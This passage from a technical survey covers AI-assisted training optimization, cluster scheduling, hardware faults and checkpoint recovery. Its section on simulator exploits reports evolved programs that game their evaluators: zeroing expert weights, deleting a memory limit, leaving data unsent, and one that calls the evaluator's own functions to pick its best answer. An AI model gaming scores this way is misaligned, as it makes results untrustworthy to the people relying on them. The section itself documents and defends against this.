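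Small tests use less compute but can mislead, because performance changes with scale. Chips inside one machine communicate over fast links, while a larger group has to use the slower network. Raina and colleagues at the chip maker AMD avoid this problem by timing individual layers on at most one machine and calculating the rest. Their estimates were within about 10% of the measured speed for runs on 32 and 64 GPUs, and within 4.7% for a run on 1,024. This is accurate enough to reject bad layouts, though a 10% error is larger than many of the gains engineers look for.

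It is also hard to check that a faster configuration still trains the same model, because some settings change the training without causing a crash. One speeds up mixture-of-experts models by dropping tokens when an expert is full. Another looks like a communication option but also makes the run add up gradients less precisely.

Amazon's system rejects settings on a list of known dangers, then compares the error, or loss, in the first training step with the original run's. In tests with deliberate faults, these checks caught all 29 faulty settings and all five code errors that affected the forward pass. They missed nine other code errors, such as a skipped gradient exchange, which changed the first loss little or not at all. Such errors are less of a danger with Amazon's agent, which changes only settings, than with an agent that rewrites the training code.

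### Solvers with cost models

Before language models could do this work, researchers tried to calculate a good layout. Alpa, which Zheng, Li and colleagues published in 2022, estimates the computation, communication and memory that each way of dividing an operation would need. An outer procedure decides where to cut the model into stages. Within each stage, an integer linear program, a standard method for choosing among discrete options under constraints, finds the most efficient combination of divisions.

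Zheng and colleagues tested Alpa on up to 64 GPUs. It matched Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's hand-tuned training software, on GPT-style models. On mixture-of-experts models, it was up to 9.7 times as fast as Microsoft's DeepSpeed on 32 GPUs, because DeepSpeed's layout worked badly across machines.

This kind of solver is only as good as its estimates of how fast each layout will run, which may miss effects such as chips slowing down under load. It also considers little beyond the layout. For example, it doesn't choose the software for sending tokens to experts, and Fan and colleagues found that the best configurations for two models also used different software for this.

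### Compiler rules discovered by AI

A compiler makes thousands of small decisions when it translates a program, mostly by rules of thumb that engineers have refined over decades. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write new rules as ordinary C++ code. The language model writes the logic, and a conventional search program then tunes the numerical thresholds.

Most of the results concern LLVM, a general-purpose compiler. One of its rules decides when to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code. After a day and a half, the search had a rule that made a Google search program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. The new rule took 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's. Improving speed was harder. The best rule by Gemini 2.5 Pro made the test program 2.4% slower than LLVM's did. Gemini 3 Pro started from that rule and produced one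 that made the program 0.61% faster than LLVM's did. A third rule, for assigning values to registers, still produced code that ran 0.15% slower than with the human-written version. All three rules are for ordinary processors.

Two further experiments used XLA, Google's compiler for machine learning. In the first, a new rule for simplifying a model's operations lowered the estimated cost by 7% compared with hand-written rules. The second used a problem from a Google contest, in which a program chooses how to divide each operation among TPUs at the lowest estimated cost within a memory limit. Alpa solves a similar problem within each stage, but here an AI system wrote the solver. The system evolved the solver on 5 public problems, and the researchers scored the solver on 20 hidden ones. In slides from October 2025, also titled *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) put the result fourth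 among 20 teams.

Both XLA results show that AI can write competitive rules for dividing a model, but they are estimated costs. Neither experiment measured a training run, so the gain in training speed is unknown.

### Agents that choose the configuration

Google researchers have also tested agents that suggest a layout for an engineer to try. *ASAP* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent the profile of a training run and a database of past fixes. In three cases, on 16 to 512 TPU chips, the agent's first suggestion was the layout that Google's engineers had already found. One of these cases was in the database. In a 16-chip case that wasn't, the new layout raised throughput by 43%. The largest gain, to 2.58 times the original throughput, also involved a larger batch, so it wasn't due to the layout alone.

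*PROMPTS*, by Ding, Han and colleagues, reports a larger test covering eight training and serving workloads on 2 to 2,048 chips. The agent's first suggestion matched the engineers' layout for seven workloads, and one of its top three suggestions matched for the eighth. These layouts improved performance by an average of 116% over the starting configurations. A conventional search found the same layouts but needed about 50 more trial runs per workload. The test is good evidence that an agent can save engineers time, but it couldn't show whether an agent can do better than the engineers, because their layout counted as the right answer.

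Amazon's system gives more direct evidence because it runs its suggestions and compares them with published configurations. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8 or 5.5, diagnoses what slows a run down, changes one setting or a group of related settings, and measures again. The table shows six of the eight public configurations that Fan and colleagues tested.

| Model | Chips | Throughput gain | MFU before and after | GPU-hours per search |
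|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 64 B200 | 164% | 3.2% → 8.5% | 204 |
| GLM-4.5 | 128 B200 | 34% | 7.2% → 9.7% | 669 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 H100 | 26% | 36.4% → 46.0% | 133 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 H100 | 17% | 30.1% → 35.3% | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 128 B200 | 7% | 22.2% → 23.7% | 394 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 128 H100 | 0% | 26.3% → 26.3% | 173 |

The agent achieved the largest gains where the starting configuration was meant for a different job or chip. The MiniMax-M2 configuration was for reinforcement learning on 128 GPUs and kept the optimizer's data in CPU memory, and the GLM-4.5 configuration was for the older H100. Vendors had already tuned the Llama-3.1-405B and Mixtral configurations for the chips in the test, and the agent improved them little or not at all.

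On Amazon's training software, even those two runs started at only 58 to 60% of the throughput that the vendors publish, and Llama-3.1-405B was still at about 64% after tuning. About 30% of the extra time came from work that the software did between training steps, which an agent can't remove if it can change only settings.

On MiniMax-M2, the best conventional search gained 56% with the same budget. An earlier agent system, *OptiCo* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gained 22%, but it can change only 11 settings. On GLM-4.5, the best conventional search gained 8% and OptiCo gained nothing.

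Part of the Amazon agent's advantage comes from written lessons from earlier searches. In a separate test on 8 GPUs, removing the agent's written guidance lowered its average gain from 88% to 67% on one model and from 49% to 43% on another. The lessons need checking, because about a fifth of them turned out to be wrong, and one wrong lesson kept a GLM-4.5 search away from the best layout.

Amazon also uses the system in production. On three models, it reports an average speedup of 1.7 times per GPU over configurations that its own experts had tuned. The largest speedup per GPU was 3.9 times, for a job that moved to half as many GPUs, so the whole job ran only about twice as fast. Amazon developed the agent on these same three models, so the speedups would probably be smaller on other models.

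Raina and colleagues had a language model search for a training configuration using AMD's speed estimates instead of full trials. For Mixtral-8x22B on 32 AMD GPUs, they report 27% more throughput than with AMD's published configuration, after less than 30 minutes of work on one machine. Amazon's agent found no improvement for Mixtral-8x22B on NVIDIA chips. The two searches started from different configurations, so their results don't conflict.

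### Joining communication and computation in one kernel

Other agents rewrite the code that moves data between chips. Normally the CPU launches a kernel that computes, then one that communicates, and part of the chip is idle during each. Newer libraries let a kernel send data to other chips while it is still computing. Varadharajan and colleagues built agents that convert existing programs to this method. One agent produces a working but slow version, and an evolutionary search then makes it faster.

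On four multi-GPU workloads, the new kernels were up to 1.57 times as fast as versions in which the CPU controlled the exchange. A DeepSeek-V3 layer ran 12% faster than it did with DeepEP, an expert-written library for exchanging tokens, used in the usual way. The gain came from processing the tokens already on the chip while the others were in transit. The model calls cost less than $10 per workload. These tests covered single layers and operations, so a whole training run would speed up by less.

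Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published a result for whole training runs. *Mixture-of-Kittens*, by Sul, Brown and colleagues, describes a kernel the company released in August 2026. The kernel handles all the communication and computation of a mixture-of-experts layer on racks of 72 linked GPUs. These layers can take more than half of Cursor's training time.

In the new kernel, some of each chip's processors fetch tokens while the rest run the experts on tokens that have already arrived. When tokens arrived 512 at a time, the forward pass of one test layer took 5.98 milliseconds because the tensor cores kept running out of work. It took 3.43 milliseconds with 2,560 tokens at a time, and slightly longer than that with 4,096 because the chips had to wait longer for the first group. The kernel also reuses a fixed block of memory for incoming tokens, so the GPU no longer has to pause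 while the CPU determines how much space to reserve.

According to Cursor, training throughput on 512 GB300 GPUs rose from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per GPU, or 41%, so the same work takes 29% less time. The baseline was the company's previous production software, which used DeepEP and Cursor's own computation kernels. If the mixture-of-experts layers had taken exactly half the training time, they must have become about 2.4 times as fast to account for the gain.

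AI did only part of this work. Sul and colleagues write that agents automated the simpler tasks, such as kernels for single operations, and "helped" a very small team with harder ones, including the combined kernel. They also say agents can write excellent kernels when given the right design directions. Cursor doesn't report what share of the code agents wrote, or how long the project would have taken without them. The 41% is the new design's gain over the old software, and it is unknown how much of that gain came from using AI.

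## Scheduling jobs on a shared cluster

Most clusters run many jobs at once, and a program called the scheduler divides the machines among them. Each job specifies the resources it needs, such as 16 GPUs, 128 CPU cores and 1 TB of memory. The scheduler decides which waiting job starts next, which machines it gets, and whether a running job must stop for a more urgent one. These decisions largely determine allocation, the share of a cluster's chip-hours assigned to jobs.

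### How capacity is stranded

Stranded capacity is free capacity that no waiting job can use. It often appears when a machine runs out of one resource but still has plenty of another. Suppose machine A has 16 free CPU cores and 32 GB of free memory, while machine B has 8 free cores and 64 GB. A job that needs 4 cores and 32 GB fits on either machine.

If the scheduler puts the job on A, it takes all of A's memory and leaves the other 12 cores idle. The next job needs 12 cores and 24 GB. The two machines together have 20 free cores and 64 GB of free memory, but the job has to wait because A has no memory left and B has only 8 free cores. If the first job goes to B instead, the second fits on A and both run.

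Accelerators can also sit idle because the free ones are scattered across servers. Suppose a cluster has four servers with eight GPUs each, and twelve small jobs need two GPUs each. If the scheduler spreads the small jobs evenly, every server has two free GPUs. A job that needs all eight GPUs of one server can't start, and allocation stays at 75%. If the scheduler packs the small jobs onto three servers, the large job gets the fourth and allocation reaches 100%.

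The best way to assign jobs to machines depends on jobs that haven't arrived yet, and a large cluster has too many possible assignments to check. Schedulers therefore rely on rules of thumb, which are short pieces of code that an AI system can rewrite.

### AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg

Borg, Google's cluster manager, first finds the machines that have room for a job and then ranks them, partly with a scoring rule. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that Google had in production. The new rule has four inputs: the CPU and memory that the job needs, and the CPU and memory that are free on the machine. It calculates the share of the free CPU that the job would take, c, and the share of the free memory, m. The score is

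score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a higher score is better. For the first job in the example above, machine B wins:

| Machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/16 = 0.25 | 32/32 = 1 | −5.5 |
| B | 4/8 = 0.5 | 32/64 = 0.5 | −3.0 |

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so they penalize placements that use up one resource faster than the other. The first two terms are smallest on machines with a lot of free capacity, so among equally balanced machines, the emptiest one gets the job. Best fit, a common packing rule, instead fills the fullest machine first. In the GPU example, favoring empty servers would be a mistake because it would spread out the small jobs. The formula suits the jobs and machines at Google and might do badly elsewhere.

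AlphaEvolve tested its candidates in a simulator of Google's data centers, which replayed historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. The winning rule also beat the production rule on more recent data that the search had not used, and Google deployed it across its whole fleet. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so no candidate could have put a job on a machine without room for it.

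For placing jobs at Google, Novikov and colleagues preferred the short program to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the program performed better and because engineers can read it, predict its decisions and debug it. For example, an engineer can check why Borg's rule selected machine B by working out both machines' scores by hand. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) lists similar drawbacks of neural networks in systems software: their behavior is opaque, they are complicated to train and deploy, and each decision takes extra computation.

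According to the public announcement by Novikov and colleagues, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute, and by May 2025 it had been in production for over a year. Recovering 0.7% is equivalent to adding about 700 machines for every 100,000. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator.

The 0.7% covers Google's whole fleet, which also runs services such as search and video. The rule considers only CPU and memory, so the result doesn't show that Google's TPU clusters train 0.7% more. Novikov and colleagues don't report how much capacity was stranded before, so it is unclear what share of it the new rule recovered.

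### The Berkeley experiments

Researchers outside Google have tried the same approach on published scheduling problems. Cheng, Liu and colleagues at UC Berkeley applied OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to 11 problems in computer systems research (*Barbarians at the Gate*, 2025). They argue that such problems suit evolutionary search because the code to change is short and a simulator can score each candidate quickly.

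Cloud providers rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at 60 to 90% below the normal price, but can take them back at any time. A scheduler using them has to finish each job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. A 2024 rule called Uniform Progress keeps the job on a steady pace. A job that needs 40 hours of work and has 60 hours to finish should have done 20 hours of work after 30. When the job falls behind, the scheduler takes any available spot machine, or a full-price machine if there is none.

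The weakness is that a spot machine may disappear after a few minutes, and the job then has to repeat its setup. The evolved rule tracks how stable the supply of spot machines has been. While the deadline is far off, it waits for a stable period instead of taking a machine that will probably disappear. The rule saved 7% more than Uniform Progress on average, and 16.7% more in the best case.

A follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested OpenEvolve and two similar programs, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It ran each of the six combinations three times, which gives a much better idea of what a typical search achieves. The last column shows the range of the six averages, compared with the human-designed rule.

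| Problem | Gain in the first paper | Time and cost of that search | Averages in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot instances, one region | 7% more saved than with the published rule | 5 hours, up to $20 | 11% higher cost to 6% lower |
| Spot instances, several regions | 26% lower cost than with a hand-written rule | 1 hour, up to $5 | 12 to 14% lower cost |
| Placing AI models on GPUs | 18.5% cheaper than with the published method | 40 minutes, up to $5 | About 20% better score |

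On the first problem, four of the six combinations did worse than Uniform Progress on average, including both that used OpenEvolve. The original search ran for 400 rounds and the new ones for only 100, so a longer search might have helped. The results on the other two problems were consistent. For scheduling across several regions, the two papers report gains from 17% to 48% in different places, so the averages over repeated runs are the safest guide. That problem also had no published solution, so the gains are over a quickly written baseline, which is easier to beat than a prize-winning one.

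Some gains were in the speed of the scheduler itself. In the first paper, OpenEvolve found an algorithm for distributing a model's experts over GPUs that balanced the load as well as an AI company's private code but ran in 3.7 milliseconds instead of 19.6. Saving 16 milliseconds matters only if the system redistributes its experts very often. On another problem, ordering database transactions as they arrive, the search only rediscovered the best published rule, which was probably in the language model's training data.

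The costs in the table leave out the researchers' work. According to Cheng and colleagues, describing the problem and building the evaluator typically takes a few hours to a few days.

*AgentServeSim* (2026) reports smaller gains from a more recent search, in which a language model rewrote the rule that decides which AI agents' requests a server processes first. The average completion time fell by 2.8%, from 2,619 seconds with the original hand-written rule to 2,546 seconds.

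### How a rule exploits a simulator

A simulator leaves out many details of the real cluster, and a search can find scheduling rules that score higher because of these omissions. Suppose a simulator assumes that jobs move between machines instantly, when a move actually takes two minutes. The search might produce a rule that moves every job to the cheapest machine after each ten minutes of work. This rule saves 10% in the simulator, but on the real cluster each job spends two of every twelve minutes moving, or 17% of its time.

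Such a rule can be sensible code, which makes the error hard to spot. The search also makes such errors more likely to matter, because it keeps the rule that scores best out of hundreds, and that score may be the best partly because the simulator overestimated it.

Other programs exploit the evaluator more openly, which is reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues found several cases:

- When the task was to balance a model's experts across GPUs, a program gave 97% of the experts zero weight, so the load looked even.
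- When the task was to place models on GPUs, a program deleted the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on.
- On Cloudcast, where the task is to copy data cheaply between clouds, a program left some of the data unsent and appeared to cut the cost by 90%.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a subtler exploit that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote for Cloudcast. The program searched the running code for the evaluator's functions, tried to use them to score several answers, and submitted the best one. Genuine programs scored about 0.01 at most, while the exploits typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above that. This filter would miss exploits with modest scores and discard a real breakthrough.

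Restricting what the search can edit prevents many of these exploits. Cheng and colleagues saw more of them when the model could rewrite the whole file than when it could change only selected passages. The Borg rule was safer still because it could only return a score. Testing on different workloads helps guard against rules that work well only under narrow conditions. When the Berkeley team developed a spot-instance rule on a single pattern of machine availability, the rule did worse on other patterns.

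Only a trial on the real cluster can show whether the simulator left out something important. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares AlphaEvolve's scheduling work and the Berkeley experiments with three other systems that also score candidates without running them on a full production cluster. Some of the five were reportedly tested on real clusters, but AlphaEvolve is the only one reported to have been used in production.

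### What scheduling can do for research clusters

Meta's two research clusters had 83% and 85% of their GPUs occupied on average. A perfect scheduler could therefore raise their output by at most 18 to 20%, if the additional jobs used the chips as well as the existing ones did. That is far more than the 0.7% from Borg's new rule, but operators may need some of the idle chips as spares.

*Kant* (2025) reports a higher allocation rate, about 93%, for a cluster with hundreds of GPUs that serves models to users. No jobs were waiting there, so the remaining 7% may have been idle for lack of demand. A research cluster has a mix of jobs that is harder to schedule, from single-GPU tests to runs on thousands of chips.

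*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) summarizes a study of Alibaba's production clusters that found several reasons why GPUs stay idle while jobs wait. The free GPUs may be scattered over many machines, too far apart on the network, on machines with no free CPU cores, or reserved for a user. A better placement rule can reduce the first three problems.

Large jobs cause another loss, because the scheduler has to collect enough chips before they can start. Suppose a job needs 512 GPUs, and these become free at a steady rate over four hours. If the scheduler holds each GPU until the last is ready, they sit idle for two hours on average, which wastes 1,024 GPU-hours. The scheduler can avoid much of this waste by running short jobs on the idle GPUs, a method called backfilling. But to avoid delaying the large job, it needs reliable estimates of how long the short jobs will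 run, and users are often bad at predicting this.

Language models may help predict how long jobs will run. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* describes SchedMate, which adds language models to existing schedulers. The models base their estimates on a job's source code, its logs and the records of earlier jobs. SchedMate also cancels bad decisions to pack jobs together.

Queueing rules designed by people can already make a large difference to how much work a cluster completes. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) simulated 1,000 jobs on 64 GPUs. Simple rules, such as first come, first served, kept 45 to 67% of the GPUs' capacity in use and completed at most 18.3 jobs per hour. The best of three more flexible rules reached 78.2% and 25.8 jobs per hour. It also cut the number of jobs that waited more than half an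 hour to 12, from as many as 156. An AI-written rule would probably help much less on a cluster that already uses a good rule than on one that takes jobs in order of arrival.

Job priorities let a cluster stay full without delaying urgent work. Low-priority experiments fill the gaps, and the scheduler stops them when a more important job arrives. The stopped jobs must repeat some of their work, so frequent interruptions can lower goodput even as allocation rises. This trade-off resembles the spot-instance problem, and rules from the Berkeley experiments might carry over, but those experiments measured rental costs, not the output of a research cluster.

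Idle reservations are partly a management problem. A team that expects to need 256 GPUs before a deadline has good reason to hold them for weeks, especially if the alternative is a long queue. The scheduler could run low-priority jobs on them in the meantime, but only if the team trusts that it will get the GPUs back as soon as it needs them.

Jobs can wait in a long queue even when a cluster's GPUs are lightly used. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports ten days of monitoring data from a GPU cluster. The median wait was almost two hours for jobs that needed a single GPU and two days for jobs that needed several, yet the GPUs averaged 29% compute utilization and used 16% of their memory. These figures don't show how many GPUs the scheduler had assigned. If jobs already held most of them, a better placement rule could recover little of the unused capacity, and the cluster would need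 faster code or a way for several small jobs to share one GPU.

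## Hardware faults, checkpoints and restarts

Faults interrupt a large training job every few hours, and one broken chip is normally enough to stop it. Goodput, the share of a run's time spent on training steps whose results are kept, depends on how often faults occur, how much work is lost each time and how fast the job restarts.

### Why one fault stops thousands of chips

All the chips have to exchange gradients at every step, so when one fails, the rest have to wait. They can't continue without it, because it may have held a part of the model that the next computation needs. The operators have to replace the faulty machine, restart the program everywhere and load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, the optimizer's data and the position in the training text. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs. Any single GPU failure meant restarting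 the whole job, and the team kept four spare machines as replacements.

GPUs in a training run depend on each other so closely that their power use can rise or fall together. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B, all the GPUs could pause at once while waiting for a checkpoint or data exchange to finish. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), these pauses could instantly change the data center's power draw by tens of megawatts.

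If chips fail independently and at the same average rate, the mean time between failures of a job is that of one chip divided by the number of chips:

M_job = M_chip / N

Llama 3 is the usual reference point. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one every 186 minutes. Each GPU was fairly reliable, with one interruption every 5.8 years, but the run used so many GPUs that interruptions were frequent. At the same rate per GPU, K2's 480 GPUs should have had a fault every four or five days, and its team did have hardware problems almost every week. A job on 131,072 GPUs, eight times as many as Llama 3 used, would run for 23 minutes between faults.

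However, the failure rate per chip varies a lot between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs at Meta, or one failure per GPU every 11 months. This is about six times the Llama 3 rate. Reflection's Beam run, on 6,144 of NVIDIA's newer GB300 GPUs, had 103 recoveries in 20.2 days, or one per GPU every 3.3 years. Reflection found that how often training was interrupted depended more on the cluster than on its own training software.

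### Crashes, hangs, slow chips and wrong numbers

Crashes are the easiest faults to notice, because the program exits with an error. Hardware caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training. Faults in the GPUs and the links between them accounted for 30.1% of all interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' main memory for 17.2%. Software can also crash a run. Beam's training, for example, stopped when its cloud credentials expired.

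Network faults often make a job hang instead. The program keeps running, but the chips wait for data that will never arrive. *Mycroft* (2025) calls such cases gray failures, because training halts without any obvious alert. On Beam, a bug in NVIDIA's communication library hid failed network cards from the training program, and the job stalled until a timer killed it. A timer that is too short would also kill healthy jobs that are briefly slow. The library's default is ten minutes (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *FFTrainer*, 2025).

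A straggler is a chip or machine that works slowly without causing an error. If one of 16,384 chips takes 20% longer than the rest, every step can take up to 20% longer. This lowers MFU rather than goodput, since the steps still count. Llama 3's training throughput also varied by 1 to 2% over the day, because midday heat changed the GPUs' voltage and clock speed.

Silent data corruption is more dangerous than a detected fault because a defective chip produces wrong numbers without triggering an error, and the gradient exchange spreads them to every other chip. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to this cause, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Heavy training loads can trigger defects that factory tests miss. If the last checkpoint already contains the error, the team has to restart from an older one and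 loses more work.

Some faults affect many machines at once, so chip failures can't be assumed to be independent. Several power failures made Reflection's whole fleet unusable, and its shared storage slowed down or became unreachable several times. Spare machines don't help if they lose power too. After an ordinary fault, operators still have to find the faulty machine before they can replace it. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examines this task for training on 504 GPUs.

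### How often to save

Let d be the time that training stops for each save, t the time between saves, M the mean time between failures and R the time a restart takes. Saving costs d in every interval t. A fault occurs every M on average and destroys half an interval of work, because it is equally likely to occur at any point between two saves. The restart then takes R. If all these losses are small, they add up:

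share of time lost ≈ d/t + t/(2M) + R/M

More frequent saves increase the first term and reduce the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

t = √(2dM)

This is Young's formula, which *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses to choose how often to save. The table applies it to Llama 3's fault rate and to a cluster with eight times as many chips. The save and restart times are illustrative.

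| Chips | M | d | R | Best t | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 186 min | 1 min | 10 min | 19 min | 16% |
| 131,072 | 23 min | 1 min | 10 min | 7 min | 72% |
| 131,072 | 23 min | 2 s | 1 min | 75 s | 10% |

In the first case, saves, repeated work and restarts each take up about 5% of training time. Meta kept Llama 3's effective training time above 90%, so its saves and restarts must have taken up a smaller share than in this example.

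The formula is no longer accurate in the second case because it divides the losses by M, which covers only the time when the job is running, while a full cycle also includes the restart. Zhao and colleagues divide by M + R instead, which gives a loss of about 53%. With either formula, a cluster of this size would waste more than half its time. Shorter saves and restarts reduce the loss to about 10% without making any chip more reliable.

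Engineers can shorten the pause for each save by writing the checkpoint in the background. Beam's full checkpoint was 7.7 TB, too much to write to storage while thousands of GPUs wait. Reflection's GPUs copied the data into CPU memory while they computed the next forward and backward passes. The optimizer updated the parameters only after the copy was complete, so the checkpoint never mixed data from two steps. A separate program then wrote the copy to storage and could finish even if the training job crashed. Reflection reports that this had a negligible effect on training speed, so storage and network bandwidth limited how often it could save.

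### Where Beam's lost time went

Beam's 77.0% goodput means the run lost 5.0 of its 21.9 days. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step. Of this, 5.5 minutes went to detecting the failure, stopping the old job and finding machines, and 4.2 minutes to starting the training program. At that length, 103 recoveries account for only a small part of the loss.

Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens in about 473,000 steps, each of which processed about 50 million tokens and took 3.1 seconds on average. It saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 13 minutes, so each fault meant repeating an estimated six or seven minutes of work on average.

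| Source of loss | Days | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster used for other purposes | 1.7 | 7.8 points |
| 103 restarts of 9.7 minutes | 0.7 | 3.2 points |
| Repeated work (estimate) | 0.5 | 2 points |
| Remainder | 2.2 | 10 points |
| Total | 5.0 | 23.0 points |

Long outages probably explain much of the remainder. A median doesn't reflect how long they last, and an average recovery time of 40 minutes instead of 9.7 would account for all 10 points. Power failures, storage problems and hangs that nobody noticed quickly could have caused such outages.

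Before the last fifth of the steps, Reflection's engineers adjusted the alert thresholds, improved the detection of hardware faults and changed how often the run saved checkpoints. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, which suggests that slow detection was part of the problem. But if the 1.7 days of other use all came before the changes, goodput excluding those days was already about 81%, and the fixes added at most 12 points rather than 19. The later period also lasted only 3.4 days, so some of the rise may be due to chance.

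Beam also lost output to slow training after each restart, which lowers MFU but not goodput. The median time to reach 95% of normal speed was 50 minutes, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before it had fully recovered. Reflection attributes the difference between its steady MFU of 21% and its average of 18% to these slow starts. The difference equals a seventh of the run's potential output, considerably more than was lost to the restarts themselves. But if slow starts explained all of it, each restart would have lost the equivalent of more than half an hour of full-speed training, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal speed. Part of the difference may come from slower training early in the run, before all the optimizations were in place.

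Beam's later training on longer texts had a goodput of 81.3% over 69 hours and 86.1% over 25 hours. ByteDance reports 97% on a comparable measure over three months on 9,600 GPUs with its ByteRobust system. Definitions differ, but these figures suggest that good engineering can keep the loss below 10% at current cluster sizes. Raising goodput from 92.3% to 100% would add only about 8% more output. Faster recovery will matter more on larger clusters, where faults are more frequent.

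### Saving to a neighbor's memory

FFTrainer, by Zhao and colleagues, saves after every step, so a fault destroys almost no finished work. It sends each machine's data to the memory of a neighboring machine instead of to storage. The training network has room for this because its links are idle most of the time. Average use was 1 to 3% on the researchers' machines.

FFTrainer also saves less data by backing up only what exists on a single machine, usually that machine's slice of the optimizer state. Data parallelism keeps identical copies of the parameters on several machines, so any surviving copy can replace a lost one. After a fault, the healthy machines save this duplicated data before they restart.

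A backup costs almost nothing if it finishes while the chips are computing. The optimizer's data takes 12 bytes per parameter, and training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the condition is

6 × tokens / C ≥ 12 / V

where C is the chip's speed in FLOP per second, V the network speed in bytes per second, and the tokens are those that one copy of the model processes per step. The number of parameters cancels out. For a chip that sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second and a network link of 50 GB per second, each copy needs at least 16,000 tokens per step. The condition is harder to meet for a mixture-of-experts model, which has optimizer data for every parameter but uses only some of them for each token.

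On 128 consumer GPUs (NVIDIA's RTX 4090), saving at every step slowed training by less than 3%. Zhao and colleagues compared recovery times with Gemini, an earlier checkpointing system unrelated to Google's model of the same name:

| Stage of recovery | Gemini | FFTrainer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the failure | 15 s | 6 s |
| Creating the software environment | 392 s | 7 s |
| Installing other software | 421 s | 0 s |
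| Reconnecting and loading the data | 166 s | 16 s |
| Total | 994 s | 29 s |

Most of the improvement comes from preparing the software in advance, which any operator can do without FFTrainer. The tenfold speedup in reconnecting and loading data is a better measure of what its design adds. Part of that speedup comes from a simpler communication library that lets machines load their data while they are still connecting to each other. The library is designed for machines that each exchange data with a few fixed neighbors, so it doesn't suit models that send tokens to experts on many machines.

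The backup is lost if a machine and the neighbor holding its copy fail together. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the chance of this is below 1% in 12 hours even on 10,000 machines, but they assume that machines fail independently. A power failure that takes down a rack could easily destroy both copies. FFTrainer therefore also saves a complete checkpoint to storage periodically, for example every 500 steps, and a run that has to use it loses the work done since that checkpoint.

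### Restarting on the same machines

Many faults end a training program without damaging the hardware. A memory error may affect only a small part of a GPU's memory, or a network link may fail briefly. Kim and colleagues cite two very different estimates of how often restarting resolves a failure. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, while a study of 256 GPUs found that restarting the training program could resolve 73%.

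Their system, Leto, prepares for these faults by keeping the model's data outside the training program. A separate program on each machine owns the GPU memory that holds the parameters and the optimizer's data, so they survive if the training program crashes. A second copy of the training program, called the shadow, has already started up and connected to the other machines. When the active program fails, the shadow takes over and continues with the data still in GPU memory.

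Leto handles damaged memory and crashes in the middle of an update. For every 1,024 blocks of GPU memory, it keeps 16 blocks of parity data in the CPU's memory, from which it can reconstruct up to 16 lost blocks. It also updates the model in small chunks and keeps the old version of each chunk until the new one is complete. After a crash, it restores the unfinished chunk and continues from there. This made each step 0.6% slower, compared with 7.1% for copying the whole model before every update.

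With a fault every ten minutes, Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds on clusters of up to 72 GPUs. For a 49-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, recovery took 19 seconds. The best existing method took 88 seconds and repeated lost work for 53 of those seconds. The share of productive time rose from 80.5% to 91.0%, and to 94.2% when Leto also saved checkpoints less often. The researchers caused these faults by killing a process, which their monitor detected in under a second. A real network hang could take minutes to detect, and Leto would not shorten that delay.

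The benefit depends on how often faults occur. Saving 69 seconds per fault saves 0.6% of a run's time at Llama 3's fault rate, but 5% when faults come every 23 minutes. Both figures assume that Leto can handle every fault, but it falls back on ordinary checkpoints when a GPU needs a reset or replacement. In a test with only such faults, Leto did slightly worse than the existing method because its protective measures still added overhead. In simulations of 131,072 GPUs with a fault every ten minutes, Leto kept productive time above 95% if all the faults left the hardware usable. If half did, its productive time was about four percentage points higher than the existing method's.

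Leto's shadow also used 2.2 GB of memory per GPU in one test, enough to crash a job that was already close to the memory limit. Leto therefore shuts the shadow down when training needs the space and restarts it in a smaller form. Recovery then takes up to 52 seconds instead of about 26.

### Training that continues without the failed chips

A run can also avoid stopping if its parts don't need to stay synchronized, which is already partly possible in reinforcement learning. In Beam's run on about 10,500 GPUs, when a group of machines generating practice attempts failed, the scheduler could replace it while training continued. Only about 16% of failures affected the trainer and forced the whole job to restart. Practice attempts on a failed machine had to restart from the beginning, and one fault across several racks caused the loss of about 7% of a batch.

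Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, is harder to split into independent parts because every chip works on the same parameters. Google has used a partial solution, called elasticity, for Gemini. When a chip fails, the run drops the group of chips around it and continues with a smaller batch until the group returns. But all the chips still pause for tens of seconds while the run reorganizes.

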